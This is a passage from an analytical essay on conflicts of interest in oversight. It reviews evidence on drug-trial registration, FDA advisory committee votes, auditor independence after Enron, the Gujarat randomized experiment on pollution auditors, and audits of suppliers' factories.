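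Kaplan and Irvin suggest that registration stopped researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the results. In 12 of the 25 later trials, some other heart-related measure showed a significant benefit, so researchers might have claimed success in about half of them under the old rules. A change in placebo use fits less well as an explanation, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. Unpublished failures can't explain the change, because almost all large trials were published.

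But in this sample all the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the difference, including a shortage of effective new heart drugs. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, so many may have been well under way before their researchers registered them.

These trials also give us reason not to blame everything on sponsors. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, and nearly all of those still found no benefit. Publicly funded researchers want positive results too. In animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, the bias in measured effects even seemed to be in the opposite direction. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits when industry was not paying, although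 the industry studies still tended to draw more favourable conclusions. One plausible reason for the smaller estimates is that overly optimistic animal results can lead a company to waste money on human trials.

### Advisers who vote on new drugs

The FDA often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on questions about a drug, though it doesn't have to follow their advice. Some of the experts have consulted for drug companies or owned shares in them, so researchers can use their votes to study financial ties without the complications of trial design.

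*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial tie only to the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of favouring the company, theirs would be 60%. For members with ties to both that company and its competitors, the odds ratio was 1.16 (54% on the same assumption), which was not statistically significant. For members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, it was 4.97 (83%).

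The result for members with several ties may mean that opposing interests cancel out. An expert who consults for five companies also has less to lose by offending one of them. But a company may invite a scientist onto its board because he or she already believes in the drug. We can't tell from the votes alone how much is due to that selection and how much to the influence of money, or who was right about the drugs.

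Other researchers found weaker effects. The campaign group Public Citizen studied 221 meetings between 2001 and 2004 and found only a weak relationship between some kinds of ties and votes, according to the Pink Sheet, a trade publication. Excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the committees' decisions. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, also found that conflicted members had a weak tendency to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but were less likely to do so under a broader definition. These results are compatible with Pham-Kanter's if most ties have little effect on votes and exclusive ones have a large effect, because averaging across all ties would hide the effect of the exclusive ones.

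### Whether conflict rules cost expertise

Companies that develop a treatment often want advice from the people who know most about it. Eastern Research Group, a consulting firm, found in a report for the FDA that committee members with more expertise were more likely to have needed a waiver for a financial conflict, but that the agency could identify possible replacements without conflicts.

Congress later tightened the rules, which let researchers study the effects of excluding members with conflicts. Cooper and Golec found that members' average expertise fell sharply and that committees became more likely to vote for approval. If the rules had removed a bias towards companies, approval votes should have become less likely. However, the drugs under review may also have changed, and more votes for approval do not necessarily mean worse decisions.

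In an earlier study, the same researchers tried to measure the quality of the votes. Committees with conflicted members agreed more often with the FDA's final decision and with stock market predictions, according to the website Policy & Medicine. Neither is a good measure of whether the votes were right. The FDA takes the committee's advice into account, which makes agreement more likely, and investors try to predict whether a drug will be approved, not whether it should be.

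Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist, made the broader case against suspicion of industry money in three essays in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015. She accepted that financial ties can cause bias but argued that outrage had replaced any weighing of their harms and benefits. According to The New Republic, she worried that researchers were avoiding work with companies to protect their reputations, and that patients might lose useful drugs as a result. In an experiment that showed this stigma, doctors rated identical research as less rigorous when told that industry had funded it. In *Understanding Bias*, Rosenbaum (2015) added that money is only one of many influences on doctors. The other biases are almost impossible to measure because doctors can't be randomly assigned to want tenure or a rise in share prices.

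Her critics were severe and included two former editors-in-chief of the same journal. *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals*, a reply in the *BMJ*, accused their former journal of misunderstanding the term "conflict of interest", since a conflict can exist without influencing anyone. An essay in *Policy Options* defended disclosure because researchers such as Lundh and colleagues could not have found a pattern across thousands of trials if the articles had not named their sponsors.

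The critics have the better argument about disclosure, because it leads to little loss of expertise. Rosenbaum's worry applies more to rules that exclude people. Her point about other motives is also sound, as the publicly funded heart trials suggest, but it is a reason for safeguards such as registration, which restrict researchers who want fame as much as those who want money.

The FDA reviews advisory committee members' financial disclosures and can grant a waiver when it judges that its need for someone's expertise outweighs the conflict, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026). Current ties have become rare on its cancer drug committee, but some advisers still have past ties. In *Financial Conflicts of Interest at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, Hayes cites an analysis of 385 meetings in which 27% had at least one voting member with an earlier financial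 tie.

The rules also focus less on the patient and consumer representatives who sit on the committees. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11% the group had received money from the company whose drug was under review. The study did not test whether these ties affected votes. More recently, the FDA has convened panels outside the committee system. According to the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, FDA leaders handpick the members of these panels with too little attention to conflicts.

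Pham-Kanter's results suggest a narrower rule than excluding everyone with a financial tie. The FDA could bar experts who advise only the company under review, the group with the largest apparent bias, and keep those who work with many companies. Pham-Kanter, now known as Kanter, told the managed-care journal AJMC that financial ties can matter a great deal, but that people have to consider the kind of tie before getting outraged.

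## Depending on a client who can leave: auditors of company accounts

A company can replace the firm that audits its accounts, whereas a drug maker can't dismiss the FDA advisers who vote against its product. American law requires publicly traded companies to have outside auditors check their accounts every year. Managers prepare the accounts, and their pay often depends on the profits they report, so shareholders and lenders want someone else to examine the figures.

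Most audits end in an unqualified or "clean" opinion, in which the auditor states that the accounts fairly present the company's finances under the accounting rules. This gives readers reasonable assurance, not a guarantee, and doesn't mean the business is sound. An auditor who objects to part of the accounts can issue a qualified opinion, or an adverse opinion if the accounts seem misleading as a whole. If the auditor seriously doubts that the company will survive the coming year, the report must include a going-concern warning, even when the accounts are accurate.

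### Why auditors fear losing a client

In the 1990s managers could hire and fire auditors at will, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*. Since 2002 US law has given that job to the audit committee, a group of directors independent of management. But the company still pays the fee, and the committee can choose another firm.

Moore and colleagues, in their 2006 article on auditor independence, cite evidence that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. Losing a client costs an audit firm more if the firm cut its price to win that client, a practice called low-balling. For example, a firm that loses $300,000 on its first audit of a company and expects to earn $100,000 a year afterwards must keep the client for three more years to break even.

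Most clients are not essential to a large audit firm, but a partner's career may depend on one of them. The drugstore chain Phar-Mor overstated its earnings by $985 million over three years while Coopers & Lybrand audited it. Investors who sued the auditors said that the partner in charge missed out on extra profit-sharing in 1988 because he hadn't sold enough of the firm's services. The next year he began selling services to relatives and associates of Phar-Mor's president.

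An audit firm that also sells a client non-audit services, such as tax advice and consulting, has more business to lose if the client leaves. It may also end up checking its own work, for example when its consultants designed the client's accounting system. But what the consultants learn about the client may help the auditors find mistakes. Sales of non-audit services grew by 26% a year between 1993 and 1999, compared with 9% for audits, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*.

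### Enron and Arthur Andersen

In June 2000 the SEC proposed banning audit firms from selling several kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. The firms lobbied hard against the plan. Kenneth Lay, chairman of the energy company Enron, wrote to the SEC that the wider role of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was "valuable to the investing public". According to Moore and colleagues, David Duncan, the Andersen partner who led the Enron audit, actually wrote the letter. The SEC settled for a weaker rule that restricted some services and made companies disclose what they paid their auditors.

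Enron disclosed that in 2000 it paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, about $1 million a week in total. In February 2001 Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. An internal email about the meeting said the fees could reach $100 million a year, and Andersen kept the client.

Enron had used partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. In late 2001 it reduced its previously reported profits by roughly $600 million and went bankrupt. Employees of its auditor, Andersen, had destroyed documents about the audit, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and almost all its staff.

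The audit fee alone gave Andersen a strong reason to keep Enron happy, although many people blamed the consulting fees. A complete ban on consulting would still have left $25 million a year at stake. Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the pressure must have been greatest on Duncan and the Houston office. Andersen had a group of internal experts to resist such pressure, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's advice on Enron.

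In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Demetrios Logothetis puts more weight on how Andersen was organised. He cites reports that partners had stronger personal financial incentives and that local offices had become more independent, which made it harder for headquarters to enforce its standards. This fits the fee explanation, because a local partner with a valuable client has the most to gain when headquarters can't easily enforce those standards.

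### Non-audit fees and reported earnings

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, tested whether auditors who sold more non-audit services let their clients manipulate earnings. They used the first disclosures made under the SEC's rule, from 3,074 companies.

One of their measures was discretionary accruals. Accruals are the part of a company's earnings that it hasn't yet received or paid in cash, such as a sale to a customer who will pay next year. Many of them require estimates, such as how many customers will never pay. Researchers predict a company's normal accruals from facts such as its sales growth, and treat the rest, the discretionary accruals, as a sign that managers may have adjusted the figures. The other measure was whether a company only just met or beat a target such as analysts' earnings forecast,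 since managers who would otherwise narrowly miss a target have a reason to adjust the figures.

Frankel and colleagues found that companies with higher non-audit fees had larger discretionary accruals and were more likely to report small positive earnings surprises. Higher audit fees had the opposite association. But the working-paper version, by Johnson, Nelson and Frankel (2002), *The Relation Between Auditor's Fees*, reports that non-audit services were associated with meeting analysts' forecasts but not other earnings targets.

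Large accruals can also have an innocent cause. If a company's sales jump in December, its customers may owe it an extra $10 million at the end of the year, and its earnings will exceed its cash receipts even though nobody has manipulated anything. Fast-growing companies may also need more consulting. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?*, adjusted accruals for each company's performance and got different results. They also found no statistically significant association between auditors' fees and whether companies met analysts' forecasts.

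Their adjustment corrects a weakness, but it may also hide some of the manipulation. A company that inflates its earnings looks like a strong performer, so researchers who allow for performance may treat part of the inflation as normal. The two studies differ mainly in how they identify manipulated earnings, and more data of the same kind wouldn't resolve that difference.

### Going-concern warnings, restatements and large clients

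Other researchers chose outcomes that are easier to observe, such as going-concern warnings. Clients dislike these warnings, which can frighten lenders and suppliers, and auditors must use a lot of judgement to decide whether to give one. Geiger and Rama (2003), in *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies*, therefore regarded the warnings as an especially relevant test of pressure from fees.

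DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied companies in financial distress. They found no significant association between the chance that an auditor would issue a warning and the non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees it received. They concluded that auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed their wish to please the client. Their test did not measure whether auditors warned about the right companies.

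Restatements come closer to measuring accuracy, because a company that restates its accounts admits that the old ones were wrong. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared companies that restated their accounts for 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that had not. Its fee data were more detailed than the public disclosures, which at first divided fees only into audits, financial information systems and "other".

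| Service | Association with restatements | Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Design of financial information systems | None that was significant | Banned |
| Internal audit work | None that was significant | Banned |
| Tax services | Fewer restatements | Allowed if the audit committee approves |
| Unspecified other services | Some evidence of more restatements | Depends on the service |

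The result for tax services may mean that auditors learn something useful about the client from tax work, or that well-run companies buy more tax advice. Restatements are also an imperfect measure, because they show only the errors that someone later found and corrected.

These studies mostly measured non-audit fees, but Ghosh (2009) notes that in economic theory the pressure on an auditor depends on the client's share of the audit firm's revenue, not on how the client's fees divide between audit and other work. A small company that pays its auditor $100,000 for the audit and $300,000 for consulting spends 75% of its fees on non-audit services, compared with 52% for Enron, but losing that company would barely reduce the auditor's revenue.

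Reynolds and Francis (2001), in *Does Size Matter?*, measured each client's importance to the local office that audited it. If dependence made auditors lenient, they should have been most lenient with the office's largest clients. Reynolds and Francis found no sign of this at the five biggest audit firms, whose auditors seemed stricter with large clients. A large client's collapse attracts more lawsuits and publicity, which may explain the caution. The finding is about the average large client, so it is compatible with a serious failure at one office, such as the Arthur Andersen office in Houston that audited Enron.

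### What these studies cannot detect

All the auditors in these studies worked for companies that had chosen and paid them. Their bias can be divided into two parts:

bias = a + b × extra fees

Comparing auditors who earn high and low fees can show the effect of each additional dollar, but not the effect of having the client choose and pay the auditor at all, because that effect is present in both groups. Suppose auditors with no tie to the client would warn about 100 companies in each group, and client-paid auditors warn about only 70, whether their fees are high or low. A researcher comparing the two groups would correctly report that extra fees made no difference, but would miss the 30 warnings that client-paid auditors failed to give in each group.

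Extra fees for consulting may make little difference because an auditor who fears losing the audit already has a strong reason to be lenient.

Even a real effect of extra fees would be hard to detect, because going-concern warnings are rare. Suppose a study covers 1,000 distressed companies, half of which pay their auditors high fees, and 10% of the low-fee half receive warnings. If high fees suppressed one warning in five, the rate in the high-fee half would be 8%. A standard significance test would detect that difference only about one time in five. Companies with strong boards may also feel safer buying consulting from their auditors, which would hide some of the harm.

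The studies are therefore good evidence against the claim that consulting fees regularly corrupted audits on a large scale, but they provide almost no evidence about the effect of being paid by the client. The experiment with 139 professional auditors, described earlier, tested this more directly and found a modest bias towards the client, but it used hypothetical cases with no real fee.

### Unnoticed bias or too little evidence

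Moore and colleagues argued in 2006 that the American system made real independence almost impossible. They thought most auditors were honest and reached favourable conclusions through motivated reasoning. In their account, a bad audit can develop over several years:

1. The auditor accepts an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules permit.
2. The client goes slightly further, and the auditor, who would have to question last year's decision to object, lets it pass.
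3. The client clearly breaks the rules, and the auditor approves the accounts in the hope that the client will fix the problem before the next audit.
4. The auditor and the client are now hiding their past decisions together.

Auditors also review figures somebody else prepared, and people are more willing to approve a self-serving proposal than to make one. Disappointing a client has immediate consequences, while a lawsuit is uncertain and years away. If this account is right, heavier penalties will have little effect in the early years, when auditors don't think they are doing anything wrong.

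Moore and colleagues wanted audit firms to sell only audits. A company would hire an auditor for a fixed period, perhaps five years, could not dismiss it during that time, and would then have to change firms. Auditors could not take jobs with clients, and they would make their own assessments instead of approving the client's.

Mark Nelson, an accounting professor at Cornell University, replied in the same journal with *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing* (2006). He objected that Moore and colleagues had neglected how recent reforms changed the behaviour of clients as well as auditors, and called for more research into the reforms' effects.

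His point about clients matters because an audit fails only when the company misstates its accounts and the auditor lets the error through. Suppose 10% of companies produce seriously misleading accounts and auditors miss 40% of those cases. Then 4% of all companies publish misleading accounts with a clean opinion. If the threat of prison halves the number of misleading accounts, that figure falls to 2%, even if auditors are as biased as before. So Moore and colleagues could be right about auditors' psychology, and Nelson could also be right that the reforms would protect investors.

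Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the audit industry had used arguments like Nelson's to defend a profitable system. The industry's use of these arguments doesn't show that they were wrong. The point about risk is stronger, because the archival studies could not have measured the harm that Moore and colleagues were most worried about, and waiting for more studies of the same kind would not have helped. But it doesn't establish that their remedies would work, and they acknowledged that the evidence on changing audit firms was mixed.

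### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after Enron and the telephone company WorldCom collapsed. The Act banned auditors from selling the companies they audit several other services, including bookkeeping, systems design and internal audit work. It required chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' accounts, and gave audit committees the power to hire auditors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline audit firms, which had previously reviewed one another.

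The bans reduced the conflict they were aimed at. Several large audit firms sold much of their consulting business, and companies also bought less of the services that were still legal. A study described in CPA Practice Advisor's *Does Providing Tax Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* suggests that regulators' actions led companies to cut or end the tax fees they paid their auditors, to make the auditors look more independent. If the restatement study is right about tax services, some of those cuts may have made audits worse.

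Nobody can say how much the bans improved audits, because they came at the same time as the new inspections, personal liability for executives and the shock of Andersen's collapse. Kinney and colleagues found that neither systems design nor internal audit work was associated with more restatements, which gives little reason to think that banning those services improved audits.

The Act also requires the partner leading an audit to hand over to another after five years, but the company can keep the same audit firm indefinitely. The new partner brings a fresh view but has the same reason to keep the client. In 2011 the PCAOB considered requiring companies to change audit firms, but it later dropped the idea. The European Union has required this since 2016, generally every ten years, with extensions in some cases.

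Italy has the longest experience with mandatory audit firm rotation. From 1975, listed companies could appoint an audit firm for three years and renew the appointment twice before they had to change firms. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, used this rule to test whether the hope of renewal made auditors lenient. They found that companies' accounts were more cautious in the final three years, when the auditor could not be reappointed. This is unusually direct evidence about dependence, because the client pays the auditor in all nine years but the prospect of renewal disappears in the last three. However, the auditor also knows the client better by then, which could explain some of the change, and more cautious accounts aren't always more accurate.

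Changing firms also has a drawback. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that the quality of Italian companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. Frequent rotation could therefore reduce bias but add random error. A long fixed appointment that the client can't end early would preserve more of the auditor's knowledge of the company and remove the fear of dismissal for most of the period.

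### American audit oversight in 2026

Public companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through compulsory fees, so an audit firm can't punish an inspector by taking its business elsewhere. But the SEC appoints the board and approves its budget, which makes the inspectors dependent on politics instead. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, though the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced most of the board, according to the law firm Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*).

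The new chairman, Logothetis, spent more than four decades in the audit profession. He wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control and use individual audits to check how well it works. The PCAOB is also relaxing QC 1000, its main rule on those systems. In June it proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In September the board adopted amendments to the rule, and the SEC approved them in November. The rule takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

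Moore and colleagues predicted in 2006 that the industry would regain influence once public anger faded. The cuts fit that prediction, but the Trump administration has also cut other agencies, some more deeply, so the audit firms' lobbying may not be the main cause. Not every change has favoured the firms. In November the PCAOB created five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). The SEC is reviewing its rules on auditor independence, and its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, denies that it plans to weaken them.

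In its 2022 and 2023 inspections, the PCAOB found that the four largest firms had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 26% of the audits it examined. The figure fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young it fell from 37% to 5% in two years. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) reports that the overall improvement between 2024 and 2025 would happen by chance only about once in 14,000 times, and suggests that inspectors or their superiors may have become more lenient.

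That calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it can't show whether audits improved or inspections became more lenient. The PCAOB doesn't choose audits at random, so a change in which ones it examined could also have lowered the rate. The essay's other evidence is circumstantial. The board approved the four reports over nine weeks instead of on one day, which might mean that some firms had persuaded it to remove findings. It also published no study explaining the improvement, although it had published one the year before. Restatements over the next few years will be a better test, because they depend less on how strict the inspectors were.

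## Changing who pays the inspector: the Gujarat experiment and factory audits

Unlike the studies of company accounts, the Gujarat experiment by Duflo and colleagues included auditors whom the client didn't choose or pay. The experiment randomly split factories into two groups for two years. Factories in one group picked and paid their own auditors, while those in the other had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned and paid.

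### The old audit system

Gujarat's audits began with a lawsuit that farmers brought in 1995 over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The state's High Court then ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory hired and paid its own auditors, who visited three times a year to take readings.

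The court's scheme had safeguards. Each four-person team needed degrees in chemistry, biology and engineering and could audit at most 15 factories a year. An audit firm could serve the same factory for only three years in a row, and the board could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

The safeguards did little good. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, by far the most common type in the experiment, cost about 40,000. According to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' 2013 report on the experiment for 3ie, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business, saying they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

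The board didn't trust the audits enough to base heavy penalties on them, according to a policy brief by Greenstone (2013). Manufacturers asked the High Court to abolish the audits because nobody used them. A Harvard teaching case, Pande (2016), reports that the court refused in 2010 and told the board to put the data "to meaningful use".

### The new rules

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Of these, 240 stayed under the old rules. The other 233 worked under new rules in 2009 and 2010, which made four changes:

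1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to pay for a real audit and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks of a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

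The analysis covers eight pollutants. Five were in the wastewater: ammonia nitrogen, dissolved solids, suspended solids, and two measures of how much oxygen the waste would consume. The other three were in the chimney gases: sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and particulates (fine specks of soot and dust).

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of factories still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. They could then compare both groups' reports with independent readings from the same period.

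### What the auditors reported

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit (75–100% of it), auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of legal readings in auditors' reports over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and back-checks, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

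Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates. The back-checks found that 59% did.

Unlike the auditors' readings, the back-checks did not cluster just below the limit. They would have if the clustering had an innocent cause, such as factories cleaning up only as much as the law required or officials setting the limit where most factories could meet it. The back-checks also included more very low readings than the auditors' reports did. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just inside the limit was cheaper than measuring how clean a factory was. Avoiding the work of measurement explains why an auditor would invent a number, but not why the invented numbers so often turned an illegal reading into a legal one.

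The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. For every 100 violations that the back-checks found, auditors reported about 35 under the old rules and about 86 under the new ones.

Factories, rather than auditors, may have caused some of the original gap. They knew when the auditor was coming but not when a back-check would happen, so they could run their pollution controls for the auditor and switch them off afterwards. An honest auditor would then report less pollution than the back-check found. But this can't easily explain the difference between the two groups, because factories in both knew their audit dates, and those facing a stricter auditor had more reason to clean up for the visit.

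About three factories in ten submitted no audit in a given year, and the new rules did not clearly change that share. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted their data to account for the missing factories, the estimated fall in false reports was 19 percentage points instead of 23, but still clear.

### The same audit firm under both sets of rules

The new rules might have worked simply by attracting better auditors. To test this, Duflo and colleagues looked at audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once. These made up 9 of the 42 firms active in the first year and 15 of the 34 active in the second.

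The same audit firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at a factory under the new rules than at one under the old rules. Across all firms the difference was 15 points, so a better mix of auditors doesn't seem to explain the result.

In this comparison, the factories audited under the old rules might really have been cleaner, because they had chosen the firm, while the others were assigned to it at random. Back-checks can correct for this, but they cover only a small part of the data. Compared with the back-checks, the same firm's reports still understated pollution by 0.15 standard deviations less under the new rules, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight. A firm with several teams could also have sent its best people where it expected a back-check, though that would itself be a response to the new rules.

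The result fits the view that these auditors could do the work but were responding to incentives. It also suggests that much of the bias was deliberate, or at least knowing. An auditor who sincerely believed his own favourable reports would have found it harder to report honestly at one factory and falsely at another in the same season.

### Which parts of the package mattered

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together because they had too few factories to test each separately. The evidence on any one part is therefore much weaker than the evidence on the package.

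The bonus is the easiest part to examine because it started a year after the other three changes. At the start of the first year, auditors working under the new rules reported about 0.22 standard deviations more pollution, so the other changes must have had some effect without the bonus. Reported pollution at those factories then drifted down, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group at the start of the second year. Duflo and colleagues attribute the jump to the bonus.

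That is plausible, but other things changed at the same time. The researchers showed auditors how accurate their first-year readings had been. They also drew new random assignments, and the number of firms working under the new rules rose from 18 to 27. The feedback or a different mix of firms could have caused part of the jump.

The bonus formula was also flawed because it averaged errors across pollutants. A reading that was too high for one pollutant could cancel one that was too low for another, so an auditor could earn the top rate by being unbiased on average, even with large random errors.

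Duflo and colleagues report what they call tentative evidence that back-checks improved accuracy on their own. Audit firms that had recently received a surprise back-check became more accurate at factories under the old rules, where they previously had no reason to expect one.

Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have worked. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees above the old price, but travelling to the factory and doing the tests cost about 26,000 more. An auditor who expected no checks would have earned more by continuing to invent readings.

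Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Random assignment without back-checks would leave a factory free to bribe whichever auditor it got. Back-checks without random assignment would leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, since leniency wins repeat business. A fixed fee without random assignment would stop factories from choosing auditors by price, but not from choosing those likely to report favourably. Anyone who adopts only some of these parts, for AI evaluations or anything else, is relying on this reasoning rather than on experimental evidence.

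### Whether the factories polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. J-PAL, the research network that ran the experiment, reports a 28% reduction in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

This finding is less certain than the change in the auditors' reports. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the difference also comes from a few extremely dirty factories audited under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They prefer the larger, uncapped estimate because those factories had long records of violations, which suggests that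 the extreme readings were real.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, which makes sense because a factory slightly over the limit faced little risk of severe punishment even if its auditor reported honestly. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

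A parallel experiment roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but in the preliminary analysis pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The researchers explain that a plant cited for a violation was still several steps away from a penalty. The estimates from the two experiments are too imprecise to establish that improving audits reduced pollution more than adding inspections did.

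Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new audit rules cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### How far the result applies elsewhere

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) questioned whether an expensive experiment was needed to show that independent auditors do better than auditors chosen and paid by the factory. The blogger thought the old system was so bad that it was a misleading baseline.

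The criticism is fair about the size of the effect. In Gujarat, the auditors' fees often didn't cover the work, and the regulator ignored the reports, so a false report carried little risk. An accounting firm that signs false accounts may face lawsuits, inspectors and angry investors. If its audits are already much better, the same reforms can't remove as many errors.

The low fees under the old system were partly a result of the conflict of interest. A factory that wanted only a passing report had no reason to pay for careful measurements, so price competition rewarded auditors who skipped them. The experiment also shows that an audit market can produce mostly worthless reports even with qualified staff, limits on workload and compulsory rotation of audit firms, all of which the old system had.

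The experiment lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues note that the back-checkers might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors.

### What Gujarat did afterwards

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court also had to consent, so the changes didn't take effect until January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and factories pay a fixed fee.

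Gujarat left out the on-site back-checks. As of 2019 officials were still reviewing the audit reports instead, according to 3ie, and a former official said the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the omission. A desk review can catch inconsistencies within a report, but not a plausible invented number. By the researchers' reasoning, assigning auditors without back-checks is open to bribery, so the experiment's results don't reliably predict how the system Gujarat adopted will perform.

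Other states studied the reforms without adopting them. Andhra Pradesh and Odisha discussed them but had no existing auditors to build on, and kept letting factories certify their own compliance.

In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors. One rule requires auditors to be assigned at random, but another lists audits for which the company under review chooses the auditor. The rules bar auditors from having a financial interest in the project they audit, and leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't address conflicts arising from how auditors are paid. Enforcement may also be a problem, since almost half the posts at the state pollution boards were vacant.

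### Audits of suppliers' factories

Western brands and retailers rely on private inspectors, called social auditors, to check whether their suppliers use child labour, underpay workers or run unsafe factories. Sometimes the brand pays for the audit and sometimes the supplier does. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, used this difference to study 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

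The researchers compared audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the results. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| The team included someone who had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained team member had taken one more training course | 2% more |
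| The team was all women, instead of all men | About 6% more |

The payment effect is about 0.6 violations per audit. On these figures, four extra training courses would offset it. Auditors with longer service also recorded more violations, though each additional year added fewer than the last. A graduate degree made no clear difference.

Nobody randomly assigned who paid for the audits. Short and colleagues learned from interviews that the brands usually decided who paid, and that a factory's record didn't influence their choice. They also allowed for the number of earlier audits, since factories tend to improve between visits. But if brands began asking suppliers to pay once conditions had improved, the supplier-paid audits would have found fewer violations even with honest auditors.

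The study also had no back-checks, so it can't show how many violations any of the auditors missed. Brand-paid audits aren't a perfect benchmark, because a brand that depends on a supplier may not welcome a long list of problems. Counting violations also gives a locked emergency exit the same weight as a poorly stocked first-aid kit. In 2012, weeks after auditors certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits.

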